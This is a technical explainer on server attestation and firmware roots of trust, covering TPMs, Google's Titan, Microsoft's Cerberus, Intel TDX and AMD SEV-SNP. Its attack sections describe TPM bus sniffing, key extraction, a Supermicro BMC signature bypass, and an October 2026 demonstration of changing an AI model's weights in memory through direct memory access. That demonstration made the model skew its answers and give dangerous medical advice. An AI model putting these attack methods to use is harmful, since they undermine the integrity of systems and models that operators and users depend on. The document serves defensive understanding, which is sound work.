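In the toy example from the first section, the register reached 38 on the clean machine and 45 on the one with the altered boot loader, so a package sealed to 38 opens only on the clean machine. Once the boot program has K, it can block later requests for K by extending the register with any number. Extending it with 5, for example, gives 7 × 38 + 5 + 3 = 274, which leaves a remainder of 72 after division by 101. An intruder who breaks in an hour later and asks for K gets an error because the register no longer holds 38. The Trusted Computing Group describes the same method for firmware secrets, which the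 firmware seals to the value before the separator so that the operating system can never open them.

The TPM also counts changes to its registers. If a register changes between steps 3 and 4, the check in step 3 is no longer valid and the program has to start again.

Firmware updates make sealing difficult in practice because they change PCR 0, which locks out even the owner. The administrator can avoid this by sealing K again to the predicted new value before installing the update. Alternatively, the policy can name a public key, and the TPM then accepts any set of PCR values signed with the matching private key. This suits an operator with thousands of servers, but old approvals stay valid, so a thief could reinstall an approved version with a known vulnerability. The operator can retire old approvals if the policy also checks a TPM counter that can only increase.

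Only the TPM that made the package can open it, so the company needs a copy of K elsewhere in case the motherboard fails. After step 4, K is in the server's ordinary memory, where the TPM no longer protects it.

### Trust on first use in NVIDIA's controller

NVIDIA's infrastructure controller, NICo, manages data-centre servers that tenants use one after another. When a server joins the pool, and again when a tenant returns it, the server boots a small program called scout. Scout sends the controller the TPM's endorsement key certificate and register values. The controller checks the certificate, sets a challenge that only the TPM can solve, and compares the register values with its reference values. If every check passes, the controller issues the network certificates that scout needs for the remaining steps. Otherwise, scout retries every minute for up to ten years, and the server stays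 out of use.

Repeating the check after each tenant makes sense because a tenant with full control of a server could have altered the firmware to spy on the next one.

The controller relies on *trust on first use*. NVIDIA assumes that a machine is clean when the controller first measures it, and the controller uses those measurements as the golden values for later starts, so it does not need reference values from the manufacturer. The controller groups golden values by vendor, product and BIOS version, so a second server of the same type must match the first unless an administrator approves the difference. This would expose tampering with one server in a delivery, provided it was not the first to arrive, but not tampering at the factory that affected the whole delivery.

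Golden values can record an insecure configuration as the approved one. Secure boot was off on the server that produced the Dell log, so if an administrator approved its registers, the controller would accept that setting at every later start and raise an alarm if somebody switched secure boot on.

Administrators can approve a single machine once, a whole type of machine, or every machine permanently. For a newly built site, NVIDIA gives an example command that accepts all machines based on PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6, and advises caution with it. Of those four, only PCR 0 identifies any code on the Dell server. NVIDIA says the purpose of the process is to check that scout stays the same, but golden values built from these PCRs would not reveal a change to scout, which is measured into PCR 4, or to the kernel, which is measured into PCR 11.

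NVIDIA also states that the method does not suit firmware outside UEFI, so it does not cover the baseboard management controller or the GPUs. The data-processing units (DPUs), which handle the server's network traffic, have no TPM. The checks also do not cover the tenant's operating system, because they run before and after the tenant uses the server.

### Why reference values are the hard part

The alternative to trust on first use is a list of expected values from the manufacturer, called a *reference integrity manifest*. *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021), by TianoCore, the open-source project behind much UEFI firmware, describes a verifier that compares the log and the registers with this manifest. The Trusted Computing Group notes in its 2026 draft that one manifest can serve a whole product family if it identifies the type of component and not the individual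 unit.

Even so, the number of valid states grows quickly. The Dell server's PCR 2 combines 29 drivers. If each driver had just two approved versions, the register could end at any of 2^29 (about 537 million) legitimate values. With the event log, the verifier needs only 58 hashes, two per driver. Somebody still has to collect these from the suppliers of every card in the server and keep them current. The Dell log identifies most of its drivers by length, address and device path rather than by name, so an administrator who finds an unknown hash may not know which supplier to ask.

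Other registers change for harmless reasons. PCR 1 changes when somebody edits the boot order. A register's final value also depends on the order of measurements, which the Trusted Computing Group treats as mostly advisory and expects to vary even between models from one manufacturer. Boot programs such as GRUB add their own measurements after the firmware has finished. Dasharo, which distributes open-source firmware, therefore warns that failing to reconstruct some registers does not mean the firmware is at fault. NVIDIA advises administrators to study past reports and keep only the registers that stay stable.

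NVIDIA has made that choice for some of its own equipment. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) covers the small computer inside a switch tray, the rack unit that holds switch chips. This computer has a server-grade CPU and a separate TPM. The TPM reports PCRs 0 to 7, but NVIDIA supplies reference values only for PCR 0 (core firmware) and PCR 7 (secure boot policy). These two are the easiest to predict, because PCR 0 depends mainly on the manufacturer's own code and PCR 7 on settings and accepted signers.

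PCR 4, which holds the measurements of the boot loaders, has no reference value, so a verifier has to rely on secure boot to have blocked any unsigned or revoked boot loader. PCR 7 records the secure boot settings.

### Separate, firmware and integrated TPMs

The specification defines the commands a TPM accepts but leaves its location open. Traditionally, the TPM is a separate chip with its own processor and memory, like the one in NVIDIA's switch tray. Software on the CPU can affect it only through its commands, and its maker can have it evaluated for resistance to physical attacks without involving the CPU's maker. The chip is slow, so the Trusted Computing Group recommends that the CPU compute the hashes and send only the results. Those results and any key the TPM releases travel over wiring on the board.

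A *firmware TPM* is a program that runs on existing hardware. It may run on the CPU in a protected mode, or on a security processor inside the CPU package, as AMD's does. It needs no extra chip and has no exposed wiring, but a flaw in any other part of the security processor's firmware may give access to the TPM's secrets.

Microsoft's Pluton, announced in 2020 with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm for Windows PCs, is a dedicated security processor on the same die as the CPU cores. It can act as the machine's TPM. It has no external bus, like a firmware TPM, but it has its own hardware, like a separate chip. Microsoft can deliver its firmware through Windows Update, which speeds up fixes but requires the owner to trust Microsoft as well as the CPU's maker.

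Cloud operators also run virtual TPMs in software, one for each virtual machine. The CNCF, a foundation for cloud software, describes a design in which a physical TPM helps certify these virtual TPMs.

### Attacks on TPMs

The exposed wiring is the cheapest part to attack. In 2019 Denis Andzakovic of Pulse Security read a disk-encryption key off the bus of a laptop with a separate TPM, using a circuit board that cost about 40 New Zealand dollars. In 2024 a researcher known as stacksmashing did the same on a Lenovo laptop in 43 seconds with a device costing less than ten US dollars. Both laptops used BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. Sealing did not protect the keys because both machines had started correctly, so their TPMs released the keys, unencrypted, to the right software.

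The researchers attacked laptops, but servers with separate TPMs have the same kind of bus, and a cloud operator's staff can open the case. As a countermeasure, TPM 2.0 already lets software set up a session that encrypts the secret in transit. Requiring a PIN before the TPM releases the secret also helps, but this is awkward for a server that has to restart unattended.

An attacker who can wire a device into the bus may be able to alter traffic as well as read it. In 2018 Jeremy Boone of the security firm NCC Group demonstrated TPM Genie, a device that changes measurements on their way to a separate TPM, which then signs a false record. For a customer who relies on remote attestation, this is more serious than a stolen disk key. Authenticated sessions can prevent this attack, and Linux has supported them since 2024. The code that takes the first measurements would also have to use them,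 and it would need a trustworthy copy of the TPM's public key to verify that it was communicating with the real chip.

*TPM-FAIL* (2019), by Daniel Moghimi, Berk Sunar and colleagues, recovered private keys from TPMs without physical access by timing their signatures. Some TPMs signed slightly faster when the secret random number used in the signature began with zeros, and enough timings revealed the key. The attack took about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes on Intel's firmware TPM, and fewer than 40,000 signatures on a separate chip from STMicroelectronics. It also recovered a server's key over a network after timing 45,000 connections. An attacker who stole an attestation key this way could sign quotes for any state of the machine. The remedy for both types of TPM is code whose running time does not depend on the secret. Intel issued a firmware update, and STMicroelectronics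 produced a corrected version of its chip.

The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate when the researchers broke it. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the company NinjaLab found another flaw that evaluation had missed. His attack, *EUCLEAK*, used about 11,000 euros of equipment to record the electromagnetic radiation of an Infineon security chip and work out its signing key. Roche demonstrated it on a login token, not a TPM, but Infineon's TPMs used the same cryptographic library, which had passed about 80 evaluations over 14 years. Infineon has corrected the library. The Common Criteria (2025) protection profile for TPMs, revised that December, adds requirements for how manufacturers handle reports of flaws.

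*faulTPM* (2023), by Hans Niklas Jacob, Christian Werling and colleagues, showed a more complete failure of firmware TPMs. With two to three hours of physical access and about 200 dollars of equipment, they disturbed the supply voltage of AMD's security processor on Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips and extracted the TPM's full internal state. They could then unseal every secret without satisfying its register policy. The weakness lies beneath the firmware that AMD can update, so the practical defences are a separate TPM, or a strong passphrase that the disk encryption combines with the TPM's secret. A short PIN is not enough, because the attacker can bypass the TPM's limit on guesses.

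In June 2025 the CERT Coordination Center reported a flaw, CVE-2025-2884, in the Trusted Computing Group's reference code, which several manufacturers build into their TPMs. A program already running on the machine could send a malformed request to read data beyond the end of a memory buffer or make the TPM stop working. The risk depends more on whether the TPM's maker copied the code than on where the TPM sits, and a firmware update fixes the flaw. The Trusted Computing Group published more corrections to the reference code in 2026, including one that added a missing check on one command, though it is unclear whether an attacker could have exploited the omission.

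A firmware update helps a remote verifier only if the verifier can tell that the TPM has installed it. The quote includes a firmware version, but a compromised TPM could report a false one. In February 2025, the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* announced keys that work only under one version of a TPM's firmware. After an update fixes a flaw, the verifier can require the TPM to prove that it can use a certified key bound to the new version, which it cannot do while running the old one.

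## Separate security chips that guard a server's firmware

A TPM stores the measurements that the server's firmware sends it, and the server starts whether or not those measurements are acceptable. Some manufacturers and cloud companies therefore add another kind of chip, which reads the firmware directly before a processor can run it and blocks start-up if the firmware is wrong. This chip is usually wired between a processor and the flash memory that holds the processor's firmware.

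The processors that need such a guard include the CPU and the baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC can install firmware updates and change the server's configuration even when the rest of the machine is off, so an intruder who replaces its firmware may keep control even after the owner reinstalls everything else.

### Checking the flash before the processor runs

Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes the start-up sequence for the chip that Google has used in its data centres for about a decade. Other designs follow much the same order, and some add a repair step (step 5 below).

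1. When the power comes on, the security chip starts first. It holds the processor in reset, a state in which the processor has power but executes nothing.
2. The chip checks itself. Titan runs code from read-only memory, tests its own memory for tampering, and verifies the signature on its own firmware before loading it.
3. The chip reads the processor's firmware from flash, hashes it and checks the signature. Titan blocks the processor's access to the flash during this check.
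4. If the signature is valid, the chip gives the processor access to the flash and releases it from reset.
5. If the signature is invalid, a chip with a recovery function overwrites the bad firmware with a good copy from protected storage and checks again. Without that function, the processor stays off.

This order avoids a weakness of the TPM, which usually has to rely on the CPU's first code to measure itself correctly. Titan reads every byte of the boot firmware itself, so altered firmware cannot misreport its own hash.

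However, the chip directly checks only the flash. The boot loader and kernel normally come from a disk, so the processor's firmware has to check or measure them after step 4. On Google's servers, the firmware can send these measurements to Titan, which depends on the firmware for them, as a TPM does.

After start-up, Titan also checks Google's signature on any update to the processor's firmware before the new version can be written to flash. An intruder who controls the operating system therefore cannot use the update process to install a permanent back door or leave the server unable to start.

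A separate guard chip still has exposed wiring, the weakness that the TPM Genie device exploited. In principle, a similar device between the guard chip and the processor could supply different firmware after the check had passed. Google's newer designs counter this by building the root of trust into a larger chip.

### Protection, detection and recovery

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its guidelines for this kind of defence, Special Publication 800-193, in May 2018. The guidelines have three aims: protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting changes that happen anyway, and recovering from them. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), the public draft, explains what each aim requires of a device.

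For protection, a signed update must be the only way to change the firmware, apart from a procedure that requires physical access to the machine. The device must also be able to refuse an older version with a known weakness. For detection, the device must check firmware before running it, and an attack that corrupts the firmware must not disable the check. For recovery, the device needs a source of genuine firmware that the attack cannot corrupt, and it must verify the signature on the replacement.

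A TPM alone meets few of these demands. If somebody corrupts the server's firmware, the TPM may hold evidence of the change, but a remote verifier has to notice it and someone else has to repair the firmware. If the corrupted firmware cannot run, the TPM receives no measurements.

Titan's published start-up steps include no automatic repair. The draft allows this: a platform can count as "protected" if it stops and leaves an administrator to restore it. It reserves "resilient" for a platform whose critical devices meet all the guidelines, including those on recovery. A cloud company can leave one server switched off, but if an attack corrupted the firmware of thousands at once, repairing them by hand would be very slow.

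Automatic repair leaves a server open to the same attack if the stored copy of the firmware has the vulnerability that the attacker used, and the server may cycle between infection and repair. Overwriting the bad firmware can also destroy evidence of how the attacker got in. Regenscheid recommends keeping a copy of the attacked firmware where practical, and notes that some administrators prefer to approve each repair for this reason.

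The guidelines apply separately to each device in the server with its own firmware, including GPUs, network adapters, storage controllers, power supplies and fans. A device too simple to protect itself may rely on another device that meets the guidelines. The guidelines do not cover the operating system, its loader or anything that runs on them, including an AI model.

### Titan, Cerberus and Intel's Platform Firmware Resilience

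Google pairs each Titan chip with one processor, such as a CPU, a BMC or a machine learning accelerator. An accelerator with a Titan chip would get the same check on its boot firmware as the host. In its description, Google does not mention its own accelerators, the tensor processing units (TPUs), or specify how much of an accelerator's firmware Titan checks. The description therefore does not establish that every TPU server has Titan chips for both the host and the accelerator.

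Each Titan chip signs reports with its own key. During manufacture, the chip generates a secret and burns it permanently into its circuits without revealing it to the provisioning machine. The chip derives its keys from that secret. The provisioning machine signs a record containing the chip's public key, and Google stores the record in a database. When a server joins Google's network, Google's systems look up its Titan in that database to confirm that the chip is genuine.

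Google's Titan chip also mixes the identity of its firmware into its keys at every start, so it can prove which version it is running. Each version carries a security number, which Google raises whenever it fixes a vulnerability. This lets Google require proof that a Titan has installed the fix, even if its earlier firmware was flawed. The Trusted Computing Group's recent firmware-bound keys for TPMs serve the same purpose, and Google contributed to that part of the specification.

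Microsoft's equivalent is Cerberus, which it offered to other companies through the Open Compute Project, a group that shares data-centre hardware designs. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Designing Open Source Data Center Security Chip* describes a microcontroller that intercepts the host's access to its flash, so the chip can keep measuring the firmware after start-up. The first draft of the Cerberus design covered only the firmware on the motherboard.

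Cerberus can supply measurements of the host, the BMC and all peripherals, including network cards and systems on a chip, according to the current version of Microsoft's *Project Cerberus*. A manifest on the server lists the authorised firmware versions. Cerberus sends its measurements to a Microsoft service, which admits the server to Azure only if they pass. Each Cerberus chip has its own identity, with a certificate chain that ends at a Microsoft certificate authority.

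Cerberus and Titan both report to the company that runs the servers. This helps protect the company against thieves, suppliers and its own staff, and Microsoft lists insiders with physical access to the hardware among the threats. A customer who distrusts the company gains much less, because the company owns the chip's certificate authority or registry and runs the verifier.

Intel's Platform Firmware Resilience (PFR) guards a server's firmware with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. PFR is meant to stop an attacker from corrupting firmware so badly that the server never starts again. Intel offered it as an option for servers with its third-generation Xeon processors, and Altera's *Intel places Platform Firmware Resilience root-of-trust code for Intel® MAX® 10 FPGAs* announced that the code was public on GitHub.

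According to an Intel technical overview quoted by the computer manufacturer Trenton Systems, the components PFR covers include the CPU's start-up firmware, the BMC, Intel's built-in management processor, the table that divides up the flash memory, and the power supply. The list does not include accelerators. PFR can replace corrupted firmware automatically and continues to monitor the firmware while the server runs.

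Intel's overview describes the FPGA as "attesting" that firmware is safe before it runs, but this refers to a local check, and the overview mentions no signed report to a remote verifier. In a sales brief for servers with PFR, Intel promises to restore "a system if malware is detected". Recovery in the NIST sense covers only firmware and its critical settings, so it would not remove malware from the operating system.

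| | Firmware covered | If the check fails | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | Boot firmware of the CPU, BMC or accelerator it is paired with | Processor cannot start | Signed with the chip's own key, checked by Google |
| Cerberus | Host, BMC and peripherals | Azure refuses the server | Tied to a Microsoft certificate, checked by Microsoft |
| Intel PFR | CPU start-up firmware, BMC, management processor, flash table, power supply | Automatic repair | No signed report in Intel's overview |

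NVIDIA's accelerator boards also carry root-of-trust chips, which NVIDIA calls external because they are outside the GPU. An external chip can guard only the flash it sits in front of, and the GPU signs a report on its own firmware with an internal key. A buyer therefore needs to know which flash each external chip checks and whether the chip's reports are signed separately from the GPU's.

NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* (2025) lists the ConnectX-7 network adapter and BlueField-3 DPU as supporting SPDM over MCTP. The SPDM protocol lets one component request signed measurements from another, and MCTP carries these messages over a server's internal management connections.

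### OpenTitan reaches production

Google designed Titan, so outsiders have to accept Google's account of how it works. OpenTitan, which Google started with several partners, is a root-of-trust chip whose design anyone can read. In March 2026, Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* that the first version, made by Nuvoton, was on sale inside Chromebooks. Google was preparing to install the chip in its data centres and expected to do so later that year.

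An owner can take control of an OpenTitan chip and decide when to update it without needing the manufacturer's signature. The chip can check its firmware with SLH-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Google has begun work on a second version that will use other quantum-resistant schemes for secure boot and attestation.

A public design lets independent engineers look for flaws, but it does not prove that a factory built a particular chip to that design. Laboratory tests help find physical weaknesses that the design files may not reveal. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested the OpenTitan chip with Google and lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains OpenTitan. The institute's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes the work as identifying vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip.

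Google also reports that engineers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for Caliptra, a root of trust that manufacturers build into data-centre chips, including accelerators.

### How altered firmware passed Supermicro's checks

BMCs are a frequent weak point. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits. In 2026 the security researcher HD Moore presented *LightsOut*, a survey of remote management controllers. It rated up to 30% of the controllers in a private sample of internal networks as trivially exploitable, and up to 21% of those exposed to the public internet. The weaknesses counted include default or weak passwords as well as software flaws.

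Supermicro offers a root of trust for the BMC on some of its server motherboards. Ivanov (2025) got one of these boards, the X13SEM-F, to run a BMC kernel that he had altered, as described in *Broken Trust*, his report for the security firm Binarly.

The first weakness was in the update check. An update file contains several regions, such as the boot loader and the kernel, and a table listing each region's start and length. The BMC reads the table, hashes the listed regions one after another and compares the result with Supermicro's signature. The table comes from the uploaded file, so whoever writes the file can choose which bytes the BMC hashes.

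Ivanov replaced 512 bytes of the kernel and copied the originals into an unused part of the file. He then rewrote the table so that it listed the kernel as three pieces:

| Piece of the kernel | Size in bytes | Where the altered table pointed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 611,840 | Its normal place |
| Middle | 512 | The saved originals, in unused space |
| Remainder | 3,491,328 | Its normal place |

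The pieces add up to the original 4,103,680 bytes in the original order. The table is one of the signed regions, so Ivanov kept a copy of the genuine table elsewhere in the file and pointed to that too. The BMC therefore hashed exactly the bytes Supermicro had signed, accepted the signature, and wrote the whole file to flash, with his 512 bytes in the kernel's normal place.

This would have mattered less if the BMC had checked the kernel again when it started, but the board's root of trust verified only the boot loader, and the altered kernel ran. Ivanov confirmed this through a debugging connection on the board. A boot loader that checked the kernel at its actual address would have found the wrong hash. A remote verifier would also have found it if it had a measurement of those addresses and a reference value for them.

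An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to upload such a file. The altered firmware then survives a restart, and control of the BMC can lead to control of the main operating system.

In January 2025, Supermicro had already tried to fix a similar flaw, found by NVIDIA's researchers, by restricting where the listed regions could start and which ones had to be signed. On another board, Ivanov bypassed this fix by placing his own table before the genuine one in the file, because the BMC used the first table it found. His table had a single entry, a region of about 45 megabytes labelled as the boot loader, which satisfied the new rules. SecurityWeek reported in September 2025 that Supermicro had attempted another patch.

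The X13SEM-F also let Ivanov install an older firmware version over a newer one, so an attacker may be able to undo even a correct patch. The NIST draft requires devices to be able to prevent such downgrades.

Ivanov still advises administrators to turn on root-of-trust features where the hardware has them. A check on the boot loader does stop attacks on it. But a buyer cannot tell from the term "root of trust" on a data sheet how far up the chain the checks go.

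### Changing an AI model in memory

In October 2026 Eclypsium, a hardware security firm in Portland, showed that an intruder could change an AI model without altering any firmware or file on the host. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, described two results on an NVIDIA computing platform. In one, the researchers tampered with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and greatly raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

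The attack relied on direct memory access, which lets a device such as a network card read and write a server's main memory without involving the CPU in each transfer. Eclypsium said that an attacker generally needs to be on a network with access to the server's DPU or BMC, and that certain security settings must be off. The attacker can then read and change code and data in memory in less than a minute without the user noticing.

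NVIDIA replied that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know. It said strong protections on memory access can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed protections exist, but said their value depends on how operators configure and use them. Eclypsium also said the method could work on other manufacturers' hardware.

Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, saw no reason to doubt the results but considered the attack fundamentally the same as earlier ones that used direct memory access. The main novelty is the target, the model's weights. Malicious code in memory may crash or leave traces that security software can look for, but a program with a few changed weights runs normally and gives different answers.

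Start-up measurements would not detect the intruder's change to the weights, because they establish only load-time integrity. The server program loads the weights into memory after start-up, and the intruder alters them there. The flash is unchanged, so the guard chip has nothing to repair, and the TPM continues to sign the original, correct values.

Hashing the weights file on disk would not help either, because the file has not changed. The server could hash the copy in memory at intervals, but at 10 gigabytes per second, a terabyte of weights would take 100 seconds, longer than the attack. The intruder could also restore the original numbers before the next check or, with write access to the same memory, alter the checking program.

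The DPU has separate firmware, so its own start-up record might reveal more. Lyakhov's *Bootkit in front of a bootkit* describes how Eclypsium bypassed secure boot on a BlueField-3, installed malicious code that loads at start-up, and used the DPU to attack the host's memory. A verifier that requested the DPU's measurements might detect altered start-up code, but not an intruder who took over the DPU's software while it was running.

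The host's start-up record can also help because it may include the settings that the attack depends on. On the Dell server in NVIDIA's manual, PCR 7 recorded that protection against direct memory access by devices was off. A verifier that required that protection would have rejected the server before anyone loaded a model onto it.

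## Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP: measurements kept inside the host processor

A TPM quote or a Titan report describes a whole server, and most of what it covers belongs to the cloud operator. A customer who rents one virtual machine learns little from it. To check the report, the customer would need reference values for firmware and a hypervisor that the operator chooses and can change at any time. A match would confirm only that the operator's approved hypervisor was running, and an ordinary hypervisor can read and alter the memory of every virtual machine it runs.

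CPU makers therefore went from measuring the whole platform to measuring one virtual machine. A *confidential virtual machine* runs inside a trusted execution environment. The CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot access, measures its initial contents and signs a report on that machine alone. The operator's software still starts, schedules and stops the machine, but the customer no longer has to trust that software with the data.

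AMD developed Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016 for the first generation of its EPYC server chips, according to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024). SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging) is an enhanced version of SEV. Intel's counterpart is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

The CPU suits this role because it works on the customer's decrypted data, so the customer has to trust it anyway. The measurements also never cross the motherboard unprotected, as they can on their way to a separate TPM.

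The report on a single virtual machine does not cover the accelerators, or the server's BIOS, hypervisor and BMC, which the customer treats as hostile. According to Intel's TDX specification (2025), there is no trusted path to devices without an extension called TDX Connect, so software in the virtual machine must encrypt whatever it sends to them.

### How TDX measures a virtual machine

Intel software called the TDX module takes the measurements. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the module runs in an isolated range of memory, between the host and the *guest* (the virtual machine). The hypervisor has to build the guest because it manages the server's memory, but it can do so only by calling the module's functions.

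1. The hypervisor requests a new guest, and the module starts an empty SHA-384 digest called the MRTD.
2. The hypervisor adds memory pages one at a time. For each page, the module feeds the address and properties into the digest.
3. For pages whose contents matter, the hypervisor calls another function, which feeds the contents into the digest in chunks of 256 bytes, each with its address. A page of 4,096 bytes takes 16 chunks.
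4. The hypervisor finalises the build. After that, nobody can add to the MRTD.

A hostile hypervisor could skip step 3 for one page and fill that page with its own code. The MRTD would then differ from the expected value, because the digest includes the name of each function along with the address. Intel allows unmeasured contents for pages that the guest's own code will wipe before use.

The first pages typically hold only the virtual firmware, the guest's equivalent of a BIOS. The MRTD therefore identifies the firmware, but not the operating system or the AI server program. The guest loads those later and can record them in four run-time measurement registers (RTMRs), which start at zero. It extends these registers by the same rule as a TPM's, using SHA-384.

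The *Attestation Report* from enclaive describes virtual firmware that measures configuration data into RTMR0, and the kernel, its boot parameters and its initial file system into RTMR1. The chain starts with the MRTD, which shows whether the expected firmware took these measurements.

The Athens security firm CENSUS tested whether a customer could predict these values (*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, 2025). It built an Ubuntu image, started it on Google Cloud and compared the registers with values it had worked out from the event log. RTMR1 matched. RTMR2 stayed at zero because the image started without a separate boot loader. CENSUS did not compute RTMR0 in advance because that register varies with events during start-up. A customer in the same position has to leave RTMR0 out of the policy or accept whatever value appears first.

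A verifier must also check the guest's settings, which the report includes. If debugging is on, the host can inspect the guest, so correct hashes don't show that the guest's data is private. Without the guest's approval, the operator can also attach a helper that moves the guest to another server. The TDX module puts a hash of the helper in the report. After the move, it recalculates the hash from its own records, so a malicious helper cannot hide itself.

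### From a local report to a signed quote

When the guest requests a report, it supplies 64 bytes of its own data. The module returns them with the measurements, the settings, its own hash and the CPU's security version. The CPU protects the result with a *message authentication code* (MAC), a check value similar to a signature, except that the same secret key creates and checks it. Only that CPU has the key, so a remote customer cannot check the report.

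Another component has to turn the report into a *quote*, which anyone can verify. On many servers that component is the quoting enclave, a program that runs in SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs.

1. On its first launch, the quoting enclave generates a random 384-bit attestation key.
2. Another Intel enclave certifies the public half, using a key for which Intel has issued a certificate to that processor.
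3. The guest passes its report to the host and requests a quote.
4. The quoting enclave uses a CPU instruction to check the MAC, without ever seeing the MAC key.
5. If the MAC is valid, the enclave signs the contents of the report. The customer receives the quote with a certificate chain that ends at Intel's root key.

The host carries the report in step 3 and later carries the quote back. It can delay or discard them, but any alteration would invalidate the MAC or the signature. Step 4 can also fail on an uncompromised machine, because an update to the microcode or the TDX module changes the MAC key. Intel advises requesting a fresh report and retrying, perhaps three to five times.

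The key that certifies the attestation key in step 2 is only 256 bits long, which Intel attributes to limitations of Sapphire Rapids processors. The longer attestation key therefore adds little protection against forgery.

On some platforms, an on-chip security engine certifies the attestation key and a small confidential virtual machine does the signing, without an SGX enclave. *TD scope metadata*, a set of tables from April 2026, lists a quote that the TDX module itself returns, which would make a separate signing program unnecessary.

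### AMD's launch digest and versioned chip key

On AMD's EPYC chips, the security processor takes the measurements. It runs only firmware that AMD has signed, as IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024) notes. This firmware computes a 384-bit launch digest while the hypervisor loads the guest's first pages. The guest's owner also supplies a policy, which can forbid debugging or migration and set a minimum firmware version. The firmware enforces the policy for as long as the guest exists and includes it in every report, according to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025).

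SEV-SNP reports have no counterpart to the RTMRs. To cover software that loads later, a designer has to make the launch digest depend on it, for instance by placing its hash in the first memory pages. Secret Network's *AMD SEV SNP attestation report key fields* describes a product whose digest covers the firmware, the kernel, two file systems and the file that lists the applications to run. A customer then has only one number to compare, but a mismatch alone does not show which part changed.

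The guest requests its report over an encrypted channel. At launch, the security processor places four secret keys in a page of the guest's memory, and the guest encrypts and numbers each message. The hypervisor carries the messages but cannot read them, nor can it alter or replay them undetected. Since October 2024 the host can also request a report on a guest. The firmware marks such a report as host-requested and fills its 64 data bytes with zeros, so the operator cannot insert data.

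The firmware normally signs with the *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key* (VCEK). It derives this key from secrets unique to the chip and from the security version numbers of the microcode and of the security processor's boot loader, operating system and SNP firmware. An update that raises one of these numbers gives the chip a new key, with its own certificate from AMD. Firmware with a known flaw therefore cannot pass for the corrected version, as is also the case with Google's Titan and the newest TPMs.

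The firmware can compute the key for its own version or any earlier one, but not for a later one, so newer firmware can still decrypt data that an older version encrypted. A chain of hashes has this property. Suppose the secret for version 9 is S, the secret for version 8 is H(S), the hash of S, and the secret for version 7 is H(H(S)). Firmware that holds version 8's secret can hash it once to get version 7's secret, but it would have to reverse the hash to get version 9's.

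This also makes it safe to let the operator choose which version the chip reports. After an update, the operator can have the chip keep signing with the old key until customers have fetched the new certificate. The firmware will not report a higher version than the installed one. The operator can also install firmware provisionally and go back to the previous version. Until the operator commits to the new firmware, the chip signs with the key for the committed version or an older one, so the key still proves a minimum version.

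A cloud company can instead load a *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key* (VLEK), which AMD derives from the firmware versions and a seed that it keeps for that company. Neither input depends on the chip, so all the company's servers with the same firmware versions appear to share one key. A thief who extracted it from one server could then sign for the others. The guest can normally choose between the VCEK and the VLEK, but the operator can disable the VCEK.

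| | Intel TDX quote | AMD SEV-SNP report |
|---|---|---|
| Guest's first contents | MRTD | Launch digest |
| Software loaded later | Four RTMRs | No separate field |
| Guest settings | Attributes, including debugging | Policy, including debugging and migration |
| Platform | CPU security version, hash and version of the TDX module | Firmware and microcode versions, chip identifier (which the operator can hide) |
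| Guest's own data | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Signing key | Attestation key of the quoting enclave | VCEK or VLEK |
| Certificate chain ends at | Intel | AMD |

### Tying a key or another report to the signature

A valid report proves that a suitable virtual machine exists somewhere, but not that the customer is connected to it. An operator could run a genuine confidential virtual machine, forward its report to the customer and collect the customer's prompts on a different machine.

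The 64 bytes of guest data close this gap. They have room for exactly two SHA-256 hashes, or one hash and a 32-byte nonce, and the CPU signs them without interpreting them. In a server built by CENSUS, the customer first sends a nonce. The server, running inside the confidential machine, generates a key pair and a certificate for the public key, then requests a quote with the nonce and the certificate's hash in the 64 bytes. The customer checks the quote and opens an encrypted connection only if the server presents the certificate whose hash is in the quote. The operator's other machine could copy the certificate but could not complete the connection without the private key.

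The same field can also tie another device's evidence to the signed CPU report. Secret Network's product fills it with the fingerprint of the connection's certificate and the nonce of the GPU's report. If each takes 32 bytes, no space remains for a nonce from the customer. The report then shows that the certificate's private key belongs to a measured machine, but not when the CPU signed the report.

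The CPU signs whatever 64 bytes the guest's software supplies, even an intruder's key if that software has been altered, so the verifier has to check the measurements before relying on the field. The approved software must also keep the private key inside the guest and prevent other programs there from requesting reports with data of their choice.

### A TPM inside the confidential machine

Disk encryption and other existing software rely on a TPM. The virtual TPMs that cloud operators usually provide run on the host, where the operator could read their keys. A confidential machine needs a TPM that runs inside the guest but is isolated from the operating system whose measurements it stores. CNCF describes placing it in the most privileged of an AMD guest's four privilege levels, or in a separate partition of an Intel guest. AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026) defines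 an interface for the module that can host it.

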